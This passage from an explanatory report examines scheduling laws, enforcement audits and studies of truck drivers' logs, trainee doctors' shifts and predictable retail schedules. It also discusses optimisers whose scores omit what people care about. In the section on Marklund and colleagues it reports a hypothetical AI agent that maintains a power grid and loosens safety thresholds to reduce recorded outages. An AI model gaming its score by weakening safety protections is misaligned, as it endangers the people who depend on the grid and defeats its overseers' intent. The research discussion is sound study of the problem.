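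The department has also tried to make compliance easier to automate. It has published recommended specifications for software that fast-food employers can use, according to Freedberg, Aghanori and Klaben Finegold in *New York City Releases Software Specifications for Fast-food Employer Fair Workweek Compliance*. If employers' programs and the department's own checks both followed these specifications, they would at least count in the same way.

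Chipotle's record is a reason to keep checking schedules after a settlement. Three years after its $20 million settlement, it was one of four fast-food companies that agreed to pay over $3 million to more than 2,430 workers, according to the New York City Central Labor Council's *The New York City Department Of Consumer And Worker Protection Secures* (2025). The alleged violations again included unstable schedules, along with dismissals without just cause.

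### Smaller cases and what they leave out

The department has also found violations in shops, which must give workers 72 hours' notice of their schedules instead of the 14 days required in fast food. In February 2025, the city announced that the clothing chain Burlington would pay more than $1.3 million to 865 workers at one shop in the Bronx. City investigators had found late schedules, hours added without consent and banned on-call shifts. Hot Topic, another clothing chain, agreed to pay over $135,000 to 64 workers on Staten Island for similar violations and for cancelling shifts at short notice.

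Other American cities have fewer published results. In Philadelphia, a steakhouse agreed to pay 90 workers $24,500, an average of $272 each. People's World's *Compensation rolls in for Chipotle workers following NYC Fair Workweek settlement* described this as the largest settlement under the city's own Fair Workweek Law. Starbucks's New York workers receive an average of about $2,400 each, but the difference could reflect the number of violations, the length of the period covered or what each side was willing to accept.

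None of these cases shows what share of employers break the rules. The Starbucks investigation began with complaints, and people are more likely to complain about bad employers. Workers who fear losing shifts may not complain at all. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Worker Protection Metrics* lists 264 Fair Workweek complaints in 2025, out of 2,494 about workers' rights. The office responsible had 13 investigators, 18 attorneys and 7 data and research staff at the end of that year. Following up complaints makes sense with so few people, but estimating how common violations are would also require checking randomly chosen employers.

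### An Italian decision on riders' shifts

Data-protection authorities can examine a scheduling program even where no law limits the schedule itself. In June 2021, the Italian authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, a food-delivery company in the Glovo group, €2.6 million. Foodinho scored its riders, and those with higher scores could book shifts earlier.

The Garante found that the company had not properly informed riders about how the system worked or ensured that the system's results were accurate. Riders also had no adequate way to contest a decision or have a person review it. A checker could have confirmed from the log that the system followed its own rule that riders with higher scores always chose first. That check would not have addressed the Garante's objections, which were about the scores and the riders' rights.

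### Which European laws require a log

European employers must already have a system for recording daily working hours, as the Court of Justice held in the Deutsche Bank case. Two newer laws concern programs that assign work.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Companies that use such a system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. In employment, the high-risk category includes systems that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. A program that ranks riders by past performance would probably be high-risk. A rostering program that considers only availability and rest rules might not be, and some conventional optimisers may not count as AI under the Act.

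These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, six months of logs would be too little for an investigation like the one into Starbucks, which covered three years. The Act is concerned with events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, so the logs need not contain the consents, payments and shift offers that New York requires.

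The Platform Work Directive applies to companies such as Foodinho that organise work through an app or website. They must tell workers and their representatives about automated systems that affect working conditions, including how work is assigned, and give authorities the same information on request. Workers can ask the company to explain significant decisions and have a person review them. The directive doesn't cover an ordinary hospital or coffee chain, even if its scheduling program is sophisticated.

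EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Until a country does so, riders there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private platform, so they must rely on data-protection law and existing national rules.

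## Whether enforced rules brought the intended results

Rest rules are meant to prevent dangerous mistakes by tired people, and New York's scheduling law is meant to let workers plan their lives. The city's audits counted violations, so they don't show whether compliance makes anyone better off. To find out, researchers have to measure both compliance and the intended outcome, and compare people affected by a change in the rules or their enforcement with people who were not. Some of the most informative studies cover American truck drivers, trainee doctors and shop workers.

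### Electronic logs for truck drivers

American truck drivers may drive for up to 11 hours between rests of at least 10 hours. Many used to record their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all of them have had to use an electronic logging device, and on 1 April 2018 the federal regulator raised the penalties for driving without one. The mandate added no new limits on hours, so it comes close to a pure test of better enforcement. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, the Department of Transportation estimated in 2015 that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

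Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested whether this happened. Large trucking companies already had the devices and committed few violations, so the mandate changed little for them. It changed much more for small companies and for owner-operators, who drive their own trucks. Bad weather or a busy year should affect both groups, so the researchers could use the large companies to estimate what would have happened anyway:

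effect of the mandate = change at small carriers − change at large carriers

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed to the same extent without the mandate. FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects* describes the data as millions of driver inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018.

Compliance clearly improved. The figures for carriers overall come from Supply Chain Dive, and those for owner-operators from the researchers' own summary, MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*

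| Share of inspections with a violation of the hours rules | Before the mandate | Light enforcement | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers overall | 6% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Owner-operators, intentional violations only | 10.6% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

Heavy Duty Trucking reports that violations fell by 36.7% under light enforcement and "a further 51.7%" under strict enforcement, but the 51.7% is almost certainly the total fall since before the mandate. A total fall of that size would have cut the overall share from 6% to 2.9%, which is closer to the 2.5% in the table than the 1.8% that two successive falls would give. For owner-operators, the total fall was 43%.

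These percentages may overstate how much more drivers rested. Intentional violations include having no log, so a driver who used to carry no logbook and now has an electronic device is no longer counted as a violator for that, even if they work the same hours. Some drivers also falsify electronic logs, as an earlier section described.

### Crashes and speeding

If illegal hours were a major cause of crashes, the carriers whose compliance improved most should have had the largest drop in crashes. The changes from 2017 to 2018 do not fit this:

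| | Crashes per week | Unsafe driving violations per week |
|---|---|---|
| Owner-operators | Up 11.6% | Up 43.4%, from 248 to 356 |
| Carriers with two to six trucks | Up by roughly as much | Up 18.6% |
| Large carriers | Slightly down, not statistically significant | Up 6.5% |

The likely explanation is that drivers tried to recover lost income, since most of those affected earn more when they deliver more. Suppose a driver used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours, averaging 60 miles per hour, and falsified the log to hide the extra hour. Once the device enforces the 11-hour limit, the driver covers only 660 miles at the same speed. Covering 720 miles now requires an average of about 65.5 miles per hour, which means speeding, following other vehicles more closely or skipping short pauses. Scott and colleagues relate this to offence displacement, the idea from criminology that people who can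 no longer commit one offence turn to another.

Small carriers also had fewer legal ways to adapt. A large carrier can leave an empty trailer at a customer's warehouse and collect a loaded one, but an owner-operator usually has to wait while the customer loads the truck, which uses up part of the day's permitted working period.

Some carriers may also have treated the limit on hours as a target. In 2011, a federal court struck down an earlier version of the mandate because the regulator had not addressed the risk that carriers would use the devices to harass drivers. The drivers' association that brought the case had surveyed more than 2,000 drivers through its foundation. FMCSA's *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014) reports that 54% said their carrier had told them to drive longer to use up their available hours, and some said it had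 woken them to do so. The association opposed the mandate, so these drivers may not be typical. But such pressure is plausible, because a dispatcher who can see that a driver has two legal hours left can ask the driver to work them.

### How strong is the evidence on crashes?

The evidence that the electronic logging device mandate did not greatly reduce crashes is stronger than the evidence that it increased them. In MHL News, the three researchers say only that there is "some evidence" of an increase. Balthrop goes further in the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, calling it likely that more speeding led to more accidents.

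The study counts crashes per week, not per mile, so if small carriers drove more miles in 2018, they would have had more crashes at the same level of safety. The team controlled for this with an index of freight shipments and the official register of carriers. Neither shows how many miles the small carriers drove, and an index of total shipments can't show whether freight moved from large carriers to small ones.

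The forecast reduction of 1,844 crashes was also small, at 2.8% of the roughly 66,600 crashes with deaths or injuries that involved American trucks and buses in 2011. The reduction should have been concentrated among drivers who had no device, so their crashes should have fallen by more than 2.8%. But a drop of a few per cent would still be hard to detect in the eight and a half months of data after the mandate began. The study therefore does not show that the forecast was wrong, although it makes a much larger benefit unlikely.

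The rise in unsafe driving violations is more convincing because it is much larger for owner-operators than for large carriers. But the count depends on what officers noticed and recorded. The study has no measure of fatigue, so the devices may have reduced fatigue while speeding cancelled out the benefit. Data from a longer period could help separate these effects, but FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the US government can't confirm whether the mandate made roads safer.

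### An earlier study that found fewer crashes

Before the mandate, the regulator commissioned a study from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute that came to a more favourable conclusion. The team collected records from 11 carriers covering up to five years, 15.6 billion miles and 82,943 crashes, and compared trucks that had electronic recorders with trucks that didn't. Its statistical model was roughly:

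log(expected crashes) = log(miles) + carrier + year + other safety equipment + type of route + b × recorder

Here, "recorder" is 1 for trucks with a recorder and 0 for the rest, and e^b is the crash rate of the first group divided by that of the second. For all crashes the ratio was 0.883, so trucks with recorders had 11.7% fewer crashes per mile. They also had 53% fewer violations of the driving limits.

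Selection could explain much of the difference in crashes. The carriers chose which trucks received recorders, and the model can only correct for the differences it includes. Driver experience is not among them. Imagine that recorders have no effect on safety, that experienced drivers crash 4.5 times per million miles, and that new drivers crash 6.5 times:

| | Miles driven by experienced drivers | Crashes per million miles |
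|---|---|---|
| Trucks with recorders | 80% | 4.9 |
| Trucks without | 50% | 5.5 |

The trucks with recorders would then have 11% fewer crashes even if the recorders had no effect. Carriers do sometimes install recorders for particular drivers. For example, the team excluded a twelfth carrier because it had deliberately put them in new drivers' trucks.

The types of crash give another reason for doubt. If recorders worked by keeping tired drivers off the road, they should mainly prevent crashes that were the truck driver's fault. But in trucks with recorders, crashes the carriers judged preventable were only 5.1% less frequent, while crashes overall were 11.7% less frequent, so the remaining crashes must have differed by more than 11.7%. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from slightly different models, but it suggests that the trucks also differed in their drivers, routes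 or surroundings.

Most of the data came from large for-hire fleets that had installed recorders voluntarily. These carriers can plan deliveries around the legal limits, but owner-operators who had relied on illegal hours had to change how they worked when recorders became mandatory. The same device could therefore make a large fleet a little safer without helping small carriers.

The two studies' findings on serious crashes are closer than their headline results. The 11.7% includes minor incidents, down to parking-lot scratches at some carriers. The Virginia Tech team found no statistically significant difference in federally recordable crashes, the serious kind that Scott and colleagues counted, or in fatigue-related crashes, which the hours rules are meant to prevent. The team attributes both results to the small number of such crashes.

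### Longer shifts for trainee doctors

Two randomised trials in American hospitals relaxed rest rules for some trainee doctors and measured whether patients did worse. *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety* recounts that the accrediting body introduced the 80-hour week in 2003, together with a limit of 24 hours per shift plus 4 hours for handing over patients. In 2011, it cut the maximum shift to 16 hours for first-year trainees.

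Both trials assigned whole training programmes at random, because trainees in one programme share a roster. Some programmes kept the standard rules, while the others could ignore the limits on shift length and the minimum time off between shifts. The 80-hour weekly limit still applied to everyone, so the trials did not test whether it protects patients.

They aimed to show that flexible rules were "noninferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. This is weaker than claiming that the rules make no difference, and how reassuring it is depends on the size of the margin.

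The surgical trial, known as FIRST, covered 117 programmes and 138,691 patients in 2014–15. *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training (2016)* reports these results:

| | Flexible rules | Standard rules |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died or had serious complications within 30 days | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| Trainees dissatisfied with their well-being | 14.9% | 12.0% |
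| Trainees who reported leaving during an operation | 7.0% | 13.2% |
| Trainees who reported handing over patients with active problems | 32.0% | 46.3% |

At the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, flexible rules would raise the odds of death or serious complications by 6%, which is about five more patients in every thousand. The difference in well-being could be due to chance, but trainees on flexible rules were more likely to say their hours harmed their personal activities.

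The last two rows may explain why the longer shifts did not clearly harm patients. A rest rule reduces fatigue, but it can also make a surgeon leave before the operation is over, and the replacement knows less about the patient. The trial measured only the combined result of these opposing effects.

iCOMPARE, a similar trial in 63 programmes for internal medicine, measured deaths within 30 days. Silber, Bellini and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules*, compared the change in each group from the year before the trial. Becker's Hospital Review's *Longer resident shifts don’t threaten patient safety, study finds* gives the rates:

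| | Year before | Trial year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible rules | 12.6% | 12.5% | −0.1 points |
| Standard rules | 12.7% | 12.2% | −0.5 points |

Mortality fell by 0.4 percentage points more under the standard rules than under the flexible rules. The flexible rules still passed the noninferiority test for mortality, which had a margin of one percentage point. But that margin equals ten extra deaths per thousand patients. The observed difference, four per thousand, may well be due to chance, but it would matter a great deal if it were real. An editorial quoted by Physician's Weekly (2019) nevertheless says "confidently" that flexible hours do not raise mortality, which is more than the trial can establish. The flexible rules failed the noninferiority test for two other measures, readmission within 30 days and prolonged hospital stays.

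Part of iCOMPARE examined whether the standard rules gave trainees more sleep. *Sleep and Alertness in a Duty-Hour Flexibility Trial in Internal Medicine* (Basner, Asch and colleagues, 2019) followed 205 first-year trainees on flexible rules and 193 on standard ones. Trainees on flexible rules slept for an average of 6.85 hours a day and those on standard rules for 7.03, a difference of 11 minutes. An average does not show whether some nights were very short. Someone who sleeps for eight hours on six nights and one hour on the seventh has the same average as someone who sleeps for seven hours every night, but is in much worse condition after the one-hour night.

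### Did the trainees work different hours?

The trials compared rules, and programmes with flexible rules did not have to use the flexibility. If most of them had kept their old rosters, the two groups would have had similar results even if long shifts are dangerous. *Pediatric resident's perception of night float system compared to 24 hours system* notes that iCOMPARE did not measure the hours trainees actually worked under flexible rules. The comment is about *Education Outcomes in a Duty-Hour Flexibility Trial in Internal Medicine* (Desai, Asch and colleagues, 2018), which found no significant difference in trainees' satisfaction with the balance between education and work.

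In FIRST, the differences in handovers and in leaving operations make it likely that rosters actually changed. The small difference in sleep in iCOMPARE is harder to interpret, because trainees may have made up for long shifts by sleeping more afterwards, or the two groups' shifts may not have differed much. Logs of the shifts worked would have helped decide between these explanations, although trainees' own reports of their hours miss some overruns.

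Studies without randomisation look more favourable to short shifts, but they are easier to misread. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients* combines 25 studies of mortality. Shorter shifts were associated with 11% lower odds of death in both surgical and non-surgical fields, and limits of 16 hours or less with 16% lower odds. The results varied widely between studies, and chance would explain almost none of the variation. When the analysis left out studies that lasted more than five years, the association in non-surgical fields disappeared. Hospital care can improve considerably over such a period for other reasons, and in a comparison of early and late years, some of that improvement will appear to come from the shorter shifts. In the two randomised trials in the analysis, shortening shifts had no significant effect on mortality.

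The accrediting body dropped the 16-hour limit in 2017. Zona Medica's *Study finds that limiting resident-physician work hours improved patient safety outcomes* describes later surveys that support the limit. Trainees reported better patient safety in 2014–2017 than in 2002–2007, but the two periods are at least seven years apart and the evidence is self-reported.

### Predictable schedules in Seattle and at Gap

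Advance-notice laws address harm more directly than limits on hours do, since unpredictability is itself part of the harm. Seattle's Secure Scheduling Ordinance, which took effect in July 2017, requires large retail and food chains to give workers 14 days' notice of their schedules and to pay extra for many later changes. New York's law requires this only of fast-food employers. Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, surveyed workers in Seattle and in comparison cities before and after the law. Seattle workers' schedules became more predictable compared with those elsewhere, and their sleep quality, well-being and economic security improved.

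The team also used the law to estimate the effect of predictability itself. Suppose the law gave 10 more workers in every hundred a predictable schedule, and 5 more in every hundred then slept well. If the law affected sleep only by making schedules predictable, a predictable schedule would raise a worker's chance of sleeping well by 5/10, or 50 percentage points. That assumption is the weak point, because workers also receive money for late changes, which can improve their economic security even if their schedules stay just as unpredictable.

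The study relies on people's own accounts of both their schedules and their well-being. Someone who feels better about work may describe the same schedule more favourably. Employers' records would have given an independent measure of compliance, as roadside inspections did in the study of truck drivers. Other changes in Seattle, such as its rising minimum wage, could also have contributed to the improvement in economic security.

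The clothing chain Gap tested scheduling practices that went beyond such laws. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert, Kesavan and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment, which randomly divided 28 shops in the San Francisco and Chicago areas into two groups. Both groups gave workers two weeks' notice of schedules and stopped using on-call shifts. One group also tried to keep shift times consistent from week to week, let workers swap shifts through an app, promised some part-time staff a minimum number of hours and added staff at busy times. Median sales in that group rose by 7%, and sales per hour of work by 5%.

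The random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Seattle survey, but the experiment covered only 28 shops, all belonging to one company. The shops also introduced the practices together, and extra staff at busy times could raise sales even if nobody's schedule became more stable. The result therefore does not show that stability alone would pay for itself. Sales figures also do not show whether the workers were better off.

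### When compliance and purpose moved together

| | What happened to the working practice | What happened to the outcome | An important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic driver logs | Recorded violations fell by about half | Crashes did not fall, and speeding rose | Fatigue, and miles driven by small carriers |
| Flexible rules for trainee doctors | Handovers fell in FIRST, and sleep barely changed in iCOMPARE | No clear harm to patients, within the chosen margins | Hours worked under flexible rules in iCOMPARE |
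| Seattle's scheduling law | Schedules became more predictable | Sleep, well-being and economic security improved | Employers' records of the schedules |
| Gap's experiment | Shops adopted several practices at once | Sales and productivity rose | The effect of each practice |

Compliance brought the intended result most clearly in Seattle. A worker who knows next week's shifts can arrange childcare immediately. The limit on driving hours works less directly. Shorter hours have to lead to more sleep, more sleep to better driving, and better driving to fewer crashes. Drivers could undo the benefit by going faster, and the way they were paid gave them a reason to. In surgery, handovers could also undo the benefit, but they resulted from following the rule itself.

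Four settings are too few to prove this pattern, and their outcomes are very different. Workers can notice better sleep within weeks, but fatal crashes are so rare that even a useful reduction may take years to detect. Part of the contrast between Seattle and the trucking study could come from what the researchers were able to measure.

An auditor can at least check driver logs for speeding, the most obvious substitute for longer hours. A log that shows 11 hours of driving complies with the limit, but if the truck covered 720 miles in that time, it averaged over 65 miles per hour, including time spent in towns and traffic. Dividing distance by driving time would flag such days. It would not detect a driver who skipped meals to keep a safe average speed, or one who followed other trucks too closely.

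## Preferences that the rules and the log leave out

An auditor can calculate a truck's average speed from its log, but not which of two legal shifts a worker would have preferred. A schedule can therefore pass every check and still draw protests from the people who have to follow it.

Suppose Ada and Ben have to cover an early shift and a late shift, and the rules allow either of them to work either one. The clinic pays for a taxi home after the late shift, which costs €20 for Ada and €14 for Ben. The optimiser minimises this cost, so it gives Ada the early shift and Ben the late one. Nobody has asked them what they would like, which leaves four possibilities:

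| Ada would prefer | Ben would prefer | The log shows | Who has the shift they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Late | Ada early, Ben late | Both |
| Early | Early | Ada early, Ben late | Ada |
| Late | Late | Ada early, Ben late | Ben |
| Late | Early | Ada early, Ben late | Neither |

In the bottom row, both would be happier if they exchanged shifts, and this would cost the clinic only €6 a day. But the log is the same in every row, so it can't show whether that is the situation. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

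P(preferences | log) = P(log | preferences) × P(preferences) / P(log)

The optimiser uses only taxi fares, so the log is equally probable whatever Ada and Ben prefer, and the equation reduces to P(preferences | log) = P(preferences). An auditor who gave the bottom row a one-in-four chance before reading the log should give it the same chance afterwards, and a thousand more days of data would not change that. If the fares changed and the optimiser reversed the shifts, the auditor would learn something about taxis but nothing about what Ada and Ben prefer.

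If a head nurse had made the roster after talking to both of them, their wishes could have influenced the entries.

### When a score names only part of what people want

In this example, the optimiser ignores the workers' preferences. It can also work against them, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their mathematical model has four parts:

- The state of the world consists of several attributes, each measured by a number. People want more of every attribute.
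- Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some of them. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.
- People's overall satisfaction depends on all the attributes.
- The optimiser's score depends on only some of them. The optimiser raises this score step by step, as far as the resources allow.

If the optimisation process settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the score is provably at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is in the score. That would improve the score, so the state would not be final.

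Here is an invented version for the clinic. The attributes are savings, rest and convenience, none of them can fall below zero, and satisfaction is their sum. The limit on resources is:

savings² + rest² + convenience² ≤ 81

The score counts only savings. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same type of formula in an example about recommending content online.

| | Savings | Rest | Convenience | Satisfaction |
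|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 3 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Optimised without rules | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Optimised with a rule that rest must be at least 4 | 8.1 | 4 | 0 | 12.1 |
| Optimised with the same minimum for convenience | 7 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

The rest rule keeps rest from falling below 4, but rest falls to exactly 4, and convenience, which no rule mentions, falls to zero. An auditor checking the third row would find full compliance, although people are worse off than before.

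Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an outcome with an attribute at its minimum need not be bad and may even be the best possible. A further theorem gives conditions under which the outcome must be bad. The main condition is that, for any level of satisfaction, the possible states that reach that level form a compact set. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the state either impossible or undesirable. If the minimum of an unnamed attribute is also low enough, optimisation will eventually bring satisfaction below any chosen level.

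To see why, take a satisfaction level such as 10. The possible states with satisfaction of at least 10 form a compact set, so one of them has the highest score. The optimiser can still beat that score by sacrificing some of an unnamed attribute. The state it reaches scores higher than any state with satisfaction of at least 10, so its own satisfaction must be below 10.

### How well the model fits a roster

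The theorem's lesson for scheduling is that a hard minimum protects only what it specifies. The two-minute rests that satisfied the rule on drivers' breaks are an extreme case, because the rule did not protect the driver's chance to eat.

The theorem about unlimited losses is less relevant. A clinic with three workers has 24,576 legal rosters a week, so staff satisfaction can't fall below its level under the worst of them. People can also resign, which limits how bad a job can get, but this affects the optimiser's choice of roster only if its score includes the cost of replacing them.

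The model also assumes that once resources run out, more of one attribute always means less of another. This is often untrue of rosters. If the two taxi fares were equal, exchanging the shifts would not change the cost, so the optimiser could return either roster, and Ada and Ben might get what they want by luck. Some attributes even improve together, as sales and stable shifts may have done in the Gap experiment.

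Finally, the model includes only one person's satisfaction. If Ada and Ben both want the early shift, no roster suits them both, however complete the score is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work.

### How much a score would have to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information it would take to specify every preference for a highly capable AI agent whose score depends only on outcomes. In one of their examples, an agent maintains a power grid's software and gets a better score for fewer outages. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. A designer who noticed this could forbid it, but there are too many such possibilities to list in advance.

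They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold. The threshold lies between the result of acting at random and the much worse result of pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill. Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the designer must supply to stay above it:

bits of information ≥ D / p

Here, p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. D measures the distance between the safety threshold and the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. If the threshold is 0.5 and the result is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer then needs at least 2.3 million bits. Marklund and colleagues think the real figure for a coding agent could be millions or billions of terabytes. The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but they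 argue that relaxing this assumption would not help enough.

The same formula gives no cause for alarm about a rostering program. The program can issue any legal roster, so if the outcome is the roster itself, p is 1 and the minimum is about two bits. A roster that maximises an irrelevant score is also likely to be about as good for the staff as a legal roster picked at random, so the gap that the theorem requires is missing. Catastrophe in this sense requires an agent with far more ways to affect the world than a rostering program has.

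Marklund and colleagues' second result is more useful here. However little information the score contains, some score combined with some limit on the agent will do better than acting at random. The limit is a penalty for moving away from a baseline. For a roster, the obvious baseline is last month's, and the penalty would make the optimiser less likely to change people's shifts for small savings. The theorem proves only that a suitable penalty exists, so someone still has to find it.

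### An older version of the problem

Both papers describe a problem that economists have studied in how workers are paid. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker who divides limited effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer does better to weaken the bonus or pay a fixed wage, even though measured output falls.

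Their model needs one change to fit an optimiser. A nurse on a fixed wage will usually still take time to explain a patient's medicines, out of habit or because she cares, whereas an optimiser does nothing for an attribute that is missing from its score and its rules. It can't be paid less, but limiting how far it may move from the existing roster has a similar effect.

The same model applies to the people around the optimiser. A manager whose bonus rewards low staff costs has a reason to set the penalty for broken requests close to zero. The truck drivers who sped up after the electronic-log mandate had a similar incentive, because their pay rewarded distance and the devices restricted only their hours.

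### Learning the missing preferences from past schedules

A program could try to infer people's preferences from old rosters instead of asking them. If Ada hasn't worked a Sunday in 52 weeks, it might add a constraint that she never works Sundays. It could also search for penalties that would explain past choices. If the head nurse always gave Ada the late shift by hand, although this cost €6 more in taxi fares, the benefit must have been worth at least €6 to somebody.

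It is hard to tell whose preferences the old rosters reflect. The head nurse may have given Ada the late shift because she was known to want it, or as a favour to Ben. If an optimiser made the old rosters, the program can at best recover that optimiser's score, with the same gaps.

Old schedules also reflect past neglect. Boston set most of its schools' start times in 1990 and planned to rotate them every five years, but never did. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, who later designed a new timetable for the city, report in *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019) that elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between start time and household income. At high schools, where early starts do the most harm, poorer students were more likely to start before 7:30. A program that learned from these start times would have learned to preserve this pattern.

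The same objection applies to a penalty for change, which protects arrangements that people have built their lives around, including those that were unfair from the beginning.

### Bids, swaps and refusals

Workers' own choices are better evidence of their preferences. If Ada and Ben voluntarily swap shifts, the auditor can conclude that at least one of them was not content with the original roster. New York's fast-food employers have to record swaps and shift offers, so some logs contain this evidence.

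The absence of a swap says less, and how much less depends on how easy swapping is. Suppose the four rows in the first table are equally likely, and that Ada and Ben swap only if both gain:

| Chance that they arrange a swap when both would gain | Chance that both would gain, given that they did not swap |
|---|---|
| 80% | 6% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 0% | 25% |

If workers can easily swap shifts through an app, a roster with no swaps suggests that few of them would gain from swapping. The lack of swaps is almost no evidence of this when each one requires a manager's signature and two phone calls. Swapping also can't help when both workers want the same shift.

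Refusals have a similar weakness. Someone who turns down extra hours probably doesn't want them, but someone who accepts may want the hours or may fear getting fewer next month.

Bids can show how strongly a person wants one shift compared with another. The clinic could give everyone ten points a week to spread over the shifts they want. If Ada puts nine points on Monday's late shift and Ben puts two on the early one, the optimiser can use these numbers as penalties for not granting those shifts. But the points don't show whether Ada's need is greater than Ben's. Her nine may be for a weekly choir practice, and his two for one of several urgent needs. Bids also provide little information when some people choose before others, as Foodinho's riders did, because the last to choose can only pick from what is left.

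### Asking people directly

In 2016, Boston's school district asked parents and staff to rate every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, on a scale from 1 to 7. To turn the answers into a score, Bertsimas and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings so that the favourite time counted as 1 and the least favourite as 0. They then averaged the ratings for each school, with parents counting twice as much as staff.

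Rescaling corrects for people who give high or low marks to everything, but it also removes information about how much they care. A parent who rates 7:30 at 1 and 8:30 at 7, because she would lose a job if the start were early, ends up with the same numbers as one who rates them at 4 and 5.

The answers did not lead to a timetable. Most people preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely even within a single school, and raising the average score slightly would have required dozens more buses. The district decided that the average meant little, because any start time would have supporters and opponents at every school.

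Fewer people replied at schools with many disadvantaged students. The team dealt with small samples by adding three imaginary parents to each school, each holding the average views of all parents in the survey. At a school where only one parent replied, the imaginary parents made up three quarters of the parents' score. This is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but it pulls scores most strongly toward the average at the schools with the fewest replies.

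People may also not know what they want until they see what is possible. *Optimization Meets Participation*, a project on school zones in San Francisco, criticises the usual practice of asking for preferences before anyone has seen a feasible map. It reports that imposing everyone's ideal constraints together often leaves no solution. It therefore proposes showing people feasible maps, letting them change the constraints, and repeating.

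### Revising the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a mathematical argument for repeating the process. In their example of an unattended optimiser, satisfaction rises at first and falls only later. The clinic's numbers follow the same pattern. Savings start at 3, and rest and convenience at 6, so saving a little more adds more satisfaction than it takes away. If rest and convenience fall at the same rate, satisfaction peaks at 15.6, when all three are at about 5.2. If someone stops the optimiser there or changes its score, everyone keeps the gain.

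The guarantee depends on three conditions. The score must include the attributes that currently bring the most satisfaction for the resources they use. The optimiser must not damage the attributes left out of the score more than its task requires; without this assumption, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. The optimiser must also change things slowly compared with how often people revise the score.

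Monthly rosters meet the last condition fairly well, because a bad one lasts four weeks and the clinic can correct the next. But someone has to find out what has happened to the unnamed attributes before each revision. The log doesn't record this, so revising the score also requires asking people or watching what they choose.

### Boston's school start times

In 2017, Boston broke the rule about slow change in a single step. Over 74% of its high school students started before 8:00, though American paediatricians recommend that teenagers start no earlier than 8:30. Start times are difficult to change because each bus serves up to three schools in a morning, so moving one school affects others. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, then at MIT, built an optimiser for the whole system.

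The district gave it goals that had emerged from public consultation:

- As many high school students as possible should start after 8:00.
- As few elementary pupils as possible should finish after 16:00.
- Schools with many special-needs students should have priority.
- Savings on buses should go to classrooms.
- The result should be fair to different groups.

The model assigned a cost to each possible start time for every school, and to each combination of start times for every pair of schools. The optimiser minimised a weighted sum of these costs.

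An auditor comparing the new timetable with the district's stated goals would have had little to criticise. The plan would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 16:00 from 33% to 15%. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), by the law professor Ellen Goodman, adds that about 54% of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the most popular hour. Under the old timetable, that share was highest among white students, at only 39%. The School Committee unanimously approved the policy behind the plan in December 2017.

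The district then issued new start times for 105 of its 125 schools, according to Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018). Some elementary schools moved from 9:30 to 7:15. Parents said their children would lose sleep and they would have to pay for afternoon care. Families with children at several schools faced up to three different bus schedules, and some teenagers would have finished too late for their jobs. Over 8,000 people signed a petition. One mother told the committee, "Your algorithm does not value our kids," according to a report collected by the parents' group QUEST.

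On 22 December, the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new times. He wrote in a letter published by WHDH that they had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

### What the optimiser had not counted

Disruption was not beyond the model. Bertsimas and colleagues list a penalty for moving a school away from its current time among the options they explored with the district. The final plan changed the start times of 84% of schools, so this penalty evidently had little or no weight in it. The model could also have included families with children at two schools, through a cost for each pair:

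cost = number of shared families × difference between the two start times

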